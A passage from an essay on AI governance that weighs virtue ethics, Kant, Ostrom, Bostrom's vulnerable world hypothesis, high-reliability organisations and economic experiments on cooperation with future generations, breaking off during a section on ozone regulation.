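The philosopher John Harris objected that good conduct has no moral worth unless people are free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu fairly reply that a naturally kind person is no less free than a callous one, so a person made kinder by a drug need not be less free either. A more serious difficulty is that untreated legislators, with the usual short-sightedness and partiality, would decide who received the treatment and what counted as an improvement. Even if the treatment worked perfectly, it would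 improve only people's motives, and a more compassionate official would still have to work out whether releasing a new AI system would do more good than harm.

Both proposals are also slow. Aristotle thought practical wisdom takes years of experience, and a child who starts school in 2027 is unlikely to run an AI company before the 2050s. Vallor's practices could help adults who already work on AI, but few are beginners whose habits are still easy to shape.

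### Students in a hurry

Some philosophers doubt that character explains much of what people do, however long they train it. This view, situationism, draws on experiments such as one from 1973, in which the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those told they were late. Students who were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help.

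In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris concluded from such findings that few people have the broad, stable traits that virtue ethics describes. Even trivial things seemed to affect whether people helped. In a 1972 experiment, 14 of the 16 people who had just found a dime in a public telephone helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who had found nothing. Other researchers had trouble repeating this result, so it deserves less weight than the finding about hurry.

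Defenders of virtue reply that a single act reveals little about character, and psychologists find that people's behaviour is much more consistent when averaged over many occasions. A late student may also have been torn between two duties, since people were waiting for his talk. Defenders add that virtue was always supposed to be rare, so we should expect most of the students to lack it. This last reply protects the theory but weakens the practical proposal. If most students at a seminary walk past a sick man when they are late, it would be unwise to rely on most engineers at an AI company to resist pressure to meet a launch date.

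A better reply is that people can learn which situations make them behave badly. A student who knows that he ignores people when he is late can leave earlier. A company can likewise protect its staff from time pressure by not announcing a release date before the tests are complete. The situationists' evidence therefore supports good institutions as much as it counts against character.

### A constitution for devils

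Immanuel Kant thought a state could work without good citizens. In the *First Supplement* to his essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that even "a race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent, in reply to the complaint that only angels could live in a republic. Each devil wants laws to protect him from the others but secretly hopes to exempt himself. They therefore need a constitution that makes their selfish aims check one another, so that in public they behave as though they had no such aims. For example, a devil who collects taxes would like to steal some of the money, but he will hesitate if a second devil audits him and wants his job.

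Kant still saw value in virtue, but he expected good morals to develop only under a good constitution, so on his view Vallor's reforms of character would have to follow reforms of government. The devils' state would not be virtuous by the definition used since Aristotle, and Miranda Fricker would grant it at most a shadow of virtue. Its lack of virtue might not matter to someone who mainly wanted humanity to survive.

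The argument is weakest on how the devils get their constitution, because each will try to write a loophole into it. Kant's answer was that hostile neighbours force a people to organise as a state to defend itself, but humanity as a whole has no such neighbours. Between states, Kant relied on commerce and a balance of power, and he admitted that nobody could use his theory to predict peace. He thought it showed only that peace was possible enough to make working for it a duty.

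Kant wanted to neutralise people's vices, but Bernard Mandeville had earlier claimed in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714) that vices such as greed and vanity could make a society prosper. Paul Smart applied this idea to thinking, and uses the term "mandevillian intelligence" for cases where individuals' shortcomings make their group more intelligent. For instance, scientists' stubborn attachment to their own theories may have helped geology during the dispute over continental drift, probably because rival theories kept their defenders long enough to be properly tested.

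Mandi Astola has extended the idea to morality. A wrathful person who enjoys punishing rule-breakers may keep a gentler group honest, and a politician who lies constantly may drive a parliament to check its facts. Astola counts only vices that improve a group's conduct steadily over a long time, which excludes lucky accidents. She and two colleagues also give an example of the reverse, in which individual virtue can harm the group. A merciful traffic officer lets off a tearful father who doesn't have his licence, but the roads would become more dangerous if all officers did the same.

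In these cases the group benefits from a mixture of characters, because the wrathful member is useful only among milder people. Competing AI companies do not obviously have such a mixture. If they all want to be first, they all speed up the race, and none of them gains by slowing it. Mandeville himself thought that vice benefited the public only where laws restrained it.

### Shared pastures

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who were neither angels nor devils and who had to share pastures, fishing grounds or irrigation water without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the arrangements that lasted tended to have eight features:

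- clear limits on what people share and who may use it
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- governments that let the users make their own rules
- for large systems, smaller organisations nested inside bigger ones

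In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, so even Kant's self-interested devils would have had reason to enforce the rule. But self-interest and trust also supported each other. Ostrom found that people kept the rules willingly as long as they saw that most others did, and a small first fine reminded an offender of the rules without making an enemy of him.

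Some of these features would suit the governance of AI. Only a few companies can build the most capable systems, so it is fairly clear whom the rules should cover. But people who share a pasture suffer themselves if it fails, whereas a group of AI companies could agree on rules that suited them and left the public exposed. In a 1999 article, Ostrom and several colleagues warned that local lessons may not carry over to global problems. Villages could each try different rules and adjust them over generations, but the world now changes faster and there is only one planet to experiment on.

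### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that neither good character nor local arrangements will be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a history in which anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks no government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world in time once the method was known. Nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce materials, but nobody knew this beforehand.

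Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people and states have the usual wide range of motives, so many are selfish and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

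Persson and Savulescu would change the third feature. Bostrom replies that this would give "only very partial protection", partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use an easily obtained weapon of mass destruction. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. The chance that *N* people are enough then rises with the logarithm of *N*. If moral enhancement halved the number to 4,000, the danger would fall by log 2 / log 8,000, or about 8 per cent. Bostrom's own rough estimate is 5 or 10 per cent.

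He is almost as pessimistic about harms to which everyone contributes a little. Some action might devastate civilization if half the world does it, and saving 1 per cent of their income might be just enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, it would take a saving of 2 per cent to tempt half of them. This would help only when the action saved each person between 1 and 2 per cent.

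But Bostrom grants that motives matter more when only a few actors have the dangerous power. Two states that could each win by striking first would be far safer if they felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do. He lists AI among the technologies that could create this temptation to strike first. So as long as only a few companies and governments can build the most capable systems, his argument allows character a larger role than his conclusion suggests.

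Bostrom thinks a general solution would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious activity, and officers review whatever it finds. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. He does not recommend building it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

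The world could leave the semi-anarchic condition by forming a singleton, a world order with one top decision-maker, which Sandberg thought humanity might not need. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) required that a singleton be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers favour one another and punish outsiders. If it were a moral code, good character and good institutions would be almost the same thing, although Vallor does not want such uniformity.

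Bostrom himself sets out the main objection to a singleton. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its citizens can emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, and its neighbours can show it a better way. Nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it, and surveillance might let it last for ever. Kant also feared a single world power, but because he thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. Such a despotism is more worrying now because modern surveillance makes its collapse less likely.

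The physician Charles Bryan (2025), in *Virtue Ethics and Postponing Human Extinction*, tries to address this worry by putting good people in charge. He favours a central world authority small enough to act quickly, whose members would together embody the classical virtues. He rejects inclusive democracy for this purpose because he thinks voters nearly always put their own interests above those of future generations. However, he agrees that virtue ethics gives little guidance in hard cases, which such an authority would exist to decide. He also doesn't explain who would choose its members, or who could remove them if power changed them.

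### How aircraft carriers learned carefulness

Some organisations have become careful without better people or a world government. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how US Navy aircraft carriers launch and land planes. One senior officer asked the researchers to imagine San Francisco's airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, covered in salt water and oil, with live bombs nearby and a crew of twenty-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aeroplane up close. Rochlin and colleagues counted carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company among the organisations that do dangerous work with very few failures, which researchers came to call high-reliability organisations.

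The carriers' crews developed their way of working by trial and error, not by design, as jets replaced propeller planes and angled decks replaced straight ones. Much of what they learned never reached the manuals. The written rules mostly record past mistakes, so a sailor can learn from them what not to do but seldom how to make the whole deck run well. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that rules, regulations and norms are necessary but "far from sufficient".

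The crew changes almost completely every forty months, so the carefulness can't depend on particular people. Long-serving petty officers carry it from ship to ship, and nearly everyone aboard teaches a junior while learning from a senior. Newcomers constantly question the old methods, which keeps the crew from growing complacent. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly rose. This is a very good example for philosophers who think that groups can have virtues of their own, because the ship stays careful after everyone who made it careful has left.

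Even the most junior sailor on a flight deck has a duty to halt flight operations if he sees a danger, without asking permission. His superiors may criticise his judgment later, but they do not punish him for a mistaken halt, and they often praise him in public for a correct one. The Academy of Management's *Want to improve hospitals?* lists the five habits that researchers now associate with organisations of this kind: sensitivity to operations, preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, resilience and deference to expertise.

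The Navy's safety record has improved. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, accidents destroyed 776 naval aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are totals, not rates per flight, and part of the improvement must have come from better ships and planes. The Navy could learn from hundreds of crashes because no single crash threatened the Navy's survival.

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that in some systems no amount of care could prevent serious accidents. He developed this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody expects or quickly understands. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. According to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), Perrow argued that a system with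 both properties will eventually have a serious accident, whatever people do to make it safer. Safety devices can even make things worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in a Michigan reactor as a precaution broke loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

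Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, disagreed with both sides. They thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, when engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. They thought the carriers proved little because carriers are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The crews understand their equipment almost completely. In peacetime, they can delay or divert a plane when the weather is bad, and safety is close to being their main goal. Even so, carrier landings still have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

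The American space shuttle was a harder case. It flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems engineers had not fully resolved, and its managers were under pressure to keep to schedule. Before the *Columbia* accident of 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to an important launch, even though its managers said safety came first. The employees were in much the same position as the seminary students who thought they were late.

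AI companies resemble the shuttle programme more than the carriers. Their engineers cannot fully explain why their systems behave as they do, and the companies exist to build and sell AI, not to keep people safe from it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that AI researchers adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, including the preoccupation with failure. This would probably help, but it would not give them the nearly complete knowledge that carrier crews have of their equipment. Companies have some control over coupling. For example, they can release a system to a few users first and make sure they can withdraw it. But if a single accident could be catastrophic, they cannot learn from hundreds of accidents as the Navy did.

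### Rules that nobody cares about

People can keep following a rule after they have forgotten its purpose. *Chapter 1 for Organizing for Reliability* retells a story, perhaps a legend, about an army gun drill that included a step nobody could explain. A veteran of the First World War recognised that the soldier performing it was holding the horses, which the gun crew no longer had.

That drill was harmless, but an empty safety rule can be dangerous because outsiders think it protects them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, found that organisations often follow risk-management procedures without reducing risk. For example, when Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in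 important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Several hundred people died in two crashes. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI could be a disaster in itself, but their finding about risk management does not depend on that.

Kant's selfish devils can police one another only if someone who would gain from exposing a fault can see it. In Törbel, anyone could count the cows. The pilots of the 737 MAX had their lives at stake but did not have the information they needed. Similarly, an AI company's rivals can see when it releases a system but not which tests it skipped. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore recommends that outside auditors examine whether a company's staff actively look for hidden weaknesses, as well as whether its safety policies exist. That examination could also become a formality if the auditors don't care what they find.

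So only some people have to care. An indifferent sailor will follow most procedures because a petty officer is watching him. But the ship depends on people who care when something happens that the manual doesn't cover, or when a rule has stopped making sense and someone has to change it. It also has to protect them. If halting a flight put a sailor's career at risk, only a very brave one would do it, and Darley and Batson's results suggest that such people are scarce under pressure. An AI company could give any engineer the authority to stop a release and promise not to punish mistaken halts, which would take much less time than making its engineers braver.

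The company would still need people with the judgment to use that authority well. The crew of a new aircraft carrier needs many weeks of practice before it can operate safely, even when it includes experienced petty officers and veterans of other ships. No one has decades of experience handling advanced AI. A company can hire people from aviation or nuclear power, where some of the habits are similar. Engineers also move between AI companies, but they bring whatever habits their last employer rewarded.

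## Experiments on patience and judgment in groups

Researchers can test how rules affect small groups by giving strangers a decision to make, paying them according to what they decide, and changing one rule at a time. Nobody can rerun the US Navy's history this way to find out why its carrier crews became careful. But most of these experiments involve a handful of people and a few dollars or euros, so they are better evidence about which rules help than about how a government would behave.

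### Leaving something for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game in which patience benefits only strangers. Five people share a pool of 100 units, which they can exchange for money, and each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills and passes to the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. Later players can't reward or punish earlier ones, so a player who cares only about money takes 20.

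The players were US residents who did small jobs online and earned 50 cents plus a bonus of up to a dollar. When they all chose for themselves, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet of the 18 pools that passed to a second group, only four were still full. Two were full for the third group and none for the fourth. In most groups that emptied a pool, only a minority had taken more than their fair share.

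In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median, the middle of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Hauser and colleagues tried the vote under harder conditions, by making a next group less likely or lowering the amount players could safely take. Between 71 and 94 per cent of later groups still found a full pool, compared with 6 per cent without a vote.

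Hauser and colleagues give two reasons why voting makes a difference. Three modest players can outvote two greedy ones, whereas without a vote one greedy player is often enough to empty the pool. Voting also reassures people who will hold back only if others do, because everyone in the group gets the same amount. With the vote, 88 per cent of players proposed 10 units or fewer.

A rough calculation shows how much each reason contributes. If 68 per cent of people are modest and groups are formed at random, all five players are modest in about 15 per cent of groups, but at least three are modest in 81 per cent. If 88 per cent of people are modest, at least three are modest in almost 99 per cent of groups. The increase from 81 to almost 99 per cent matters because a pool has to survive every group that uses it, and its chance of surviving five groups in a row rises from about 35 to 93 per cent.

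These results are a problem for the summative account, on which a group is patient when most of its members are. Most players were patient even without a vote, but their groups still emptied the pools. The voting groups' patience depended on the voting rule, which only a group can have. But the members' characters still mattered. If the players had been Kant's race of devils, they would all have proposed 20 units, and the median would have been 20. Kant's constitution works because each devil fears what the others might do to him, so it would not protect people who do not exist yet, whom nobody has to fear.

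The vote also had to bind everyone to work well. In another version, three players had to accept the median of their own proposals while the other two took whatever they liked. Only 32 per cent of later groups found a full pool. When Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate longer games, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations if everyone had to accept the vote, compared with 1.5 per cent if only three players did.

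Other remedies have had some success. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let players in a similar game punish members of their own group, which helped only partly. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment in which one student in each group of three had to speak for future people. These groups made more sustainable choices, even though the other members didn't have to heed that student.

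Hauser and colleagues point out that real future generations, unlike those in the game, will be our relatives, will probably be richer than we are, and may have better technology. They also excluded almost half of the people they recruited for failing at least one of two tests of whether they understood the rules, so the remaining players may have been more thoughtful than most voters.

### A danger that starts at an unknown point

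Players in that game gave up money for other people. With many dangerous technologies, the people who decide would suffer too, which ought to make them more careful. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a collective-risk game. Six students each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing that money, and the researchers varied the size of the risk.

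When the chance of losing the money was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one group did, and at 10 per cent none did. Failing at 10 per cent made financial sense, because a student who kept all €40 could expect to go home with €36, compared with €20 if everyone paid a fair share. At 90 per cent, students who all refused to pay could expect only €4 each, so the groups that failed could expect less than if everyone had paid a fair share.

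In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players make nonbinding proposals and pledges before contributing, whereas Milinski's students could not discuss what to do. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each and ten €1 each. Each contributed chip earned everyone in the group €0.05. Unless the group contributed 150 chips, every member lost €15.

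In some groups, Barrett and Dannenberg made the size of the loss uncertain, from €10 to €20. In others they made the threshold uncertain, from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold after the students had paid.

| What the students did not know | Average pledge | Average contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips | 8 of 10 |
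| Size of the loss | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips | 0 of 10 |

Students who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but gave about half as much. Among students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed to reach it, one person had broken a pledge.

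The prices of the chips explain why. Suppose a student knows that the threshold is 150 and expects the other nine to give 135 between them. Her 15 chips cost €6 and save her from losing €15, so she gains by keeping her word. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to her, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, so they would all be better off if each of them bought one more, but none has a selfish reason to.

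In a later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups still cooperate under uncertainty if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough, and that behaviour changes sharply around a certain width. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews such experiments, an uncertain threshold is also better than no threshold.

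AI companies are more like the students who did not know the threshold, because nobody knows how capable a system can become before it is too dangerous to build. If the experiments are a good guide, more vivid warnings about how bad a disaster would be will not do much to increase cooperation. Tests that narrowed down where the danger begins might do more, though they would have to narrow it a lot. The students at least agreed that a threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, whereas AI developers still disagree about whether there is one.

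### Patient plans that a group abandons

A group may also plan to be patient and then change its mind, even though none of its members has changed theirs. Economists describe a person's patience with a discount factor, which is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains for her if she has to wait a year for it. Suppose two people with an equal say manage a fund. One has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9, and they choose the option with the higher average of their two valuations. They can take ten units now or thirteen in a year. They must also plan now for a choice between ten units in year 10 and thirteen in year 11.

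| | Value to the impatient member | Value to the patient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 units in a year | 6.5 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 units in year 10 | 0.010 | 3.49 | 1.75 |
| 13 units in year 11 | 0.006 | 4.08 | 2.04 |

The pair take the ten units now but plan to wait for the thirteen in the later choice. When year 10 arrives, they again choose between ten units at once and thirteen in a year. The averages are again 10 and 9.1, so the pair abandon their plan and take the ten units, even though the impatient member has always wanted the ten and the patient member has always wanted to wait.

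The reason is that the impatient member hardly cares about anything ten years away, so the plan reflects almost entirely what the patient member wants. As the date approaches, the impatient member starts to care again. More generally, if member *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and discount factor δᵢ, the group values a unit in year *t* at

*D*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢδᵢᵗ

The ratio *D*(*t* + 1)/*D*(*t*) measures how willing the group is to wait from year *t* to the next. For this pair it rises from 0.70 at the start toward the patient member's 0.9, reaching about 0.90 by year 10. They will wait for thirteen units rather than take ten a year earlier only if the ratio is above 10/13, or about 0.77.

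Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that other methods besides averaging have this problem. Suppose a group's members have different discount factors, and the group combines their preferences into a single ranking of plans. If the ranking follows the members whenever they all agree, and no one member dictates it, then it cannot be consistent over time. Voting does not help either, because majorities can prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, so a group can be inconsistent even when each member is consistent, as in the discursive dilemma.

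*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) tested how people handle such conflicts by having each subject choose payments for other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects favoured the present as the theory predicts, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the theorem depends on an assumption Jackson and Yariv had not made explicit, that the group judges the future in the same way every year. For the pair, this means that each member's preferences always count equally. A group can instead stay consistent by changing the weights as time passes. In year τ, member *i* should have the weight

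*w*ᵢ(τ) = *w*ᵢ(0)δᵢ^τ / Σ *w*ⱼ(0)δⱼ^τ

By year 10 this gives the patient member about 99.7 per cent of the weight in the pair's decision, so the pair would stick to their plan. Millner and Heal also argue that the experiment did not test consistency over time, because the subjects made each choice only once. To test it properly, researchers would have to wait and then ask the subjects whether they still wanted what they had chosen.

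Millner and Heal use an example to show that giving one member nearly all the say can be fair. Twin sisters inherit a fortune, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves most of hers. If the planner came back after ten years and divided what was left equally again, Bertha would rightly complain that she was paying for Ada's spending. The fair planner leaves Bertha with more because Ada has already had her share. Similarly, the impatient member of the pair got her way at the start, so she has less claim to get it again in year 10.

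Millner and Heal find this solution less plausible when different people make the decision each time. They imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. In every generation some citizens are greedy and others care about their descendants, and the two sides bargain over how much oil to extract. Citizens born later can hardly accept a small say on the grounds that they got their way at the start, because they were not alive then. Humanity has the same problem, since most of the people alive today will not be making its decisions a century from now.

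The result casts some doubt on plans to be careful with AI later. A company's directors may sincerely decide to hold back a future system and then release it when the time comes, even though none of them has changed their values. The arithmetic also suggests making binding commitments early. At the start, the impatient member gives up less than 0.004 units by promising to wait in year 10. By year 10, she gives up 3.5 units by keeping the promise, so she needs to have made it in a form she cannot easily undo.

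### Whether some groups are generally more intelligent

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked on various tasks for up to five hours. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people solved puzzles, negotiated, made moral decisions and brainstormed. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest.

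Woolley and colleagues called the common factor collective intelligence. In the second study, it predicted how well groups did on a separate architectural design task (coefficient 0.36). Members' average IQ barely predicted it (0.05). The better groups had members who were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and they shared the talking more equally. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* reported another experiment, in which a single factor explained 49 per cent of the variation among groups that met face to face and 41 per cent among groups that communicated only by text.

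A committee can take turns more fairly without replacing its members, so this finding would be good news for anyone who hopes that humanity can become wiser quickly. But Crede and Howardson (2017) argued in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor in group performance. Scores on different tasks could rise and fall together for other reasons, for example if some groups were not trying. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the original finding in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

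An independent analysis by Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups. The collective intelligence factor correlated modestly (0.26) with performance on other tasks, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.10 to 0.40. Members' IQ had a correlation of only 0.06, but few of the studies had measured it, so Rowe and colleagues thought it was too early to say that collective intelligence matters more.

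Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others published a larger reanalysis the same year, using data from 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which was better predicted by how a group worked together than by the skill of its individual members. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) uses a data set of the same size to divide the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning. Woolley is an author of both papers, so neither is a fully independent check on her earlier work.

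Even if the factor is real, it may not amount to wisdom. *High-performing teams* summarises an analysis by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, who concluded that a single factor appears only on well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles and numerical reasoning. When groups had to plan, handle conflict or make decisions with mixed motives, their performance depended on several separate abilities. Deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system is much more like these tasks than like a puzzle. Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom may therefore apply to groups too, and a committee that solves puzzles quickly could still be bad at judging when to wait.

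### Citizens who deliberate about AI

Researchers can't score answers to AI policy questions against known correct ones, so they often study how people's opinions change when they have time to think. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public and give the participants balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, then take the survey again.

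The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberation held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. They discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI systems that help make decisions about people, for example in employment, healthcare and housing. They also considered what consumers should be entitled to and whether the developers of these systems or the organisations that use them should be legally responsible.

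The lab compared the participants with control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans who did not deliberate. If an AI scandal had broken that month, for instance, it might have shifted everyone's opinions. Without control groups, the organisers could have mistaken that shift for an effect of discussion. But the Colorado sample was small. If half of 52 people support a proposal, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

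In an earlier experiment with a control group, participants became more supportive overall of using AI in public decisions after learning about specific uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. This suggests that opinions about AI can change, and that some of the worry in ordinary polls may come from unfamiliarity. It does not show whether the participants became wiser. They may have corrected a prejudice, or they may have learned more about what the systems could do than about how they could fail.

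Participants in a deliberative poll also give up nothing when they recommend waiting, unlike the players in Hauser's game, and usually nobody has to follow their advice. Meta, for example, has held forums with the Stanford lab on how AI chatbots should behave. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that one of them involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. That forum was more international than most polls, but Meta still decides what its chatbots do. The citizens' assemblies that O'Sullivan proposes would have real authority, so their members might deliberate more carefully, but companies would also have more reason to try to influence them.

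### From five strangers to states

In Hauser's game a computer carried out the result of the vote, so nobody could agree to take 10 units and then take 20. A government can similarly bind the companies in its own country. If a law requires every AI developer to complete certain tests before a release, and the courts enforce it, a cautious company need not worry that a domestic rival will skip them. The experiment is therefore fairly encouraging for national regulation, provided that most legislators or voters care about the future.

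The version in which two of the five players ignored the vote more closely resembles relations between states. Hauser and colleagues compare it to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries. If three states agreed to limit AI development and two others carried on, there would be no world government to make those two comply. The three might reasonably fear that their restraint was pointless, and one of them might soon leave.

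States also act through representatives, who may behave differently from the people they represent. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues let groups elect people to play the collective-risk game for them. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer representatives to make up the difference. The groups usually still avoided disaster, but only because there were enough fair players to exploit, which would not be true if every country elected a hard bargainer.

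In other ways the experiments may understate how well states can cooperate. The students in Magdeburg were anonymous and played for real only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Governments deal with one another for decades, and they can inspect, trade and retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that a treaty can make cooperation worthwhile by restricting trade with countries that stay out, if those countries would lose more from the restrictions than they gain by not joining. They also mention technical standards that become more useful to each country as others adopt them. Neither method requires knowing exactly where the danger begins.

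Groups don't always need an enforcer, either. When Barrett and Dannenberg's students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss by relying only on pledges that anyone could break. So if governments could agree on a clear point at which AI becomes too dangerous, and could see how close each of them was to it, they might keep their promises out of self-interest. But a government that expects to gain a decisive lead from AI has an incentive to break its promise. The students had no such incentive, because they all lost the same amount if their group failed and none could win anything by crossing the threshold first.

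Hauser and colleagues also imposed the vote on their players, whereas states would have to accept such a rule before it could bind them. A state that expects to win a race for advanced AI is like a player who already plans to take 20 units, and it has good reason to refuse a vote if it thinks the others will choose 10.

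## How long restraint took with earlier technologies

Despite such incentives to press ahead, governments, companies and scientists have all at times stopped doing dangerous things they could have continued. Von Neumann hoped that the species had "a congenital ability to come through". If it does, the way people have handled dangerous technologies since his time should show signs of it.

One sign would be a short response lag, the time between recognizing a danger and mounting an effective collective response. People can reasonably disagree about both dates. In the table, the lag runs from a prominent early warning to the main agreements or rules that followed.

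| Technology | Warning | Response | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963; Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 18 and 23 years |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 47 years, and the Soviet Union broke it |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Voluntary moratorium, 1974; US guidelines, 1976 | 1 and 3 years |
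| Mirror life | 2024 | US ban on federal funding, 2026 | Under 2 years, but the response is incomplete |

### Ozone and the market for substitutes

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Although nobody had yet measured any damage, many Americans stopped buying the spray cans, and the US government banned most of them from 1978. But manufacturers kept finding new uses for CFCs in cooling, foam and electronics, and most other governments did little.

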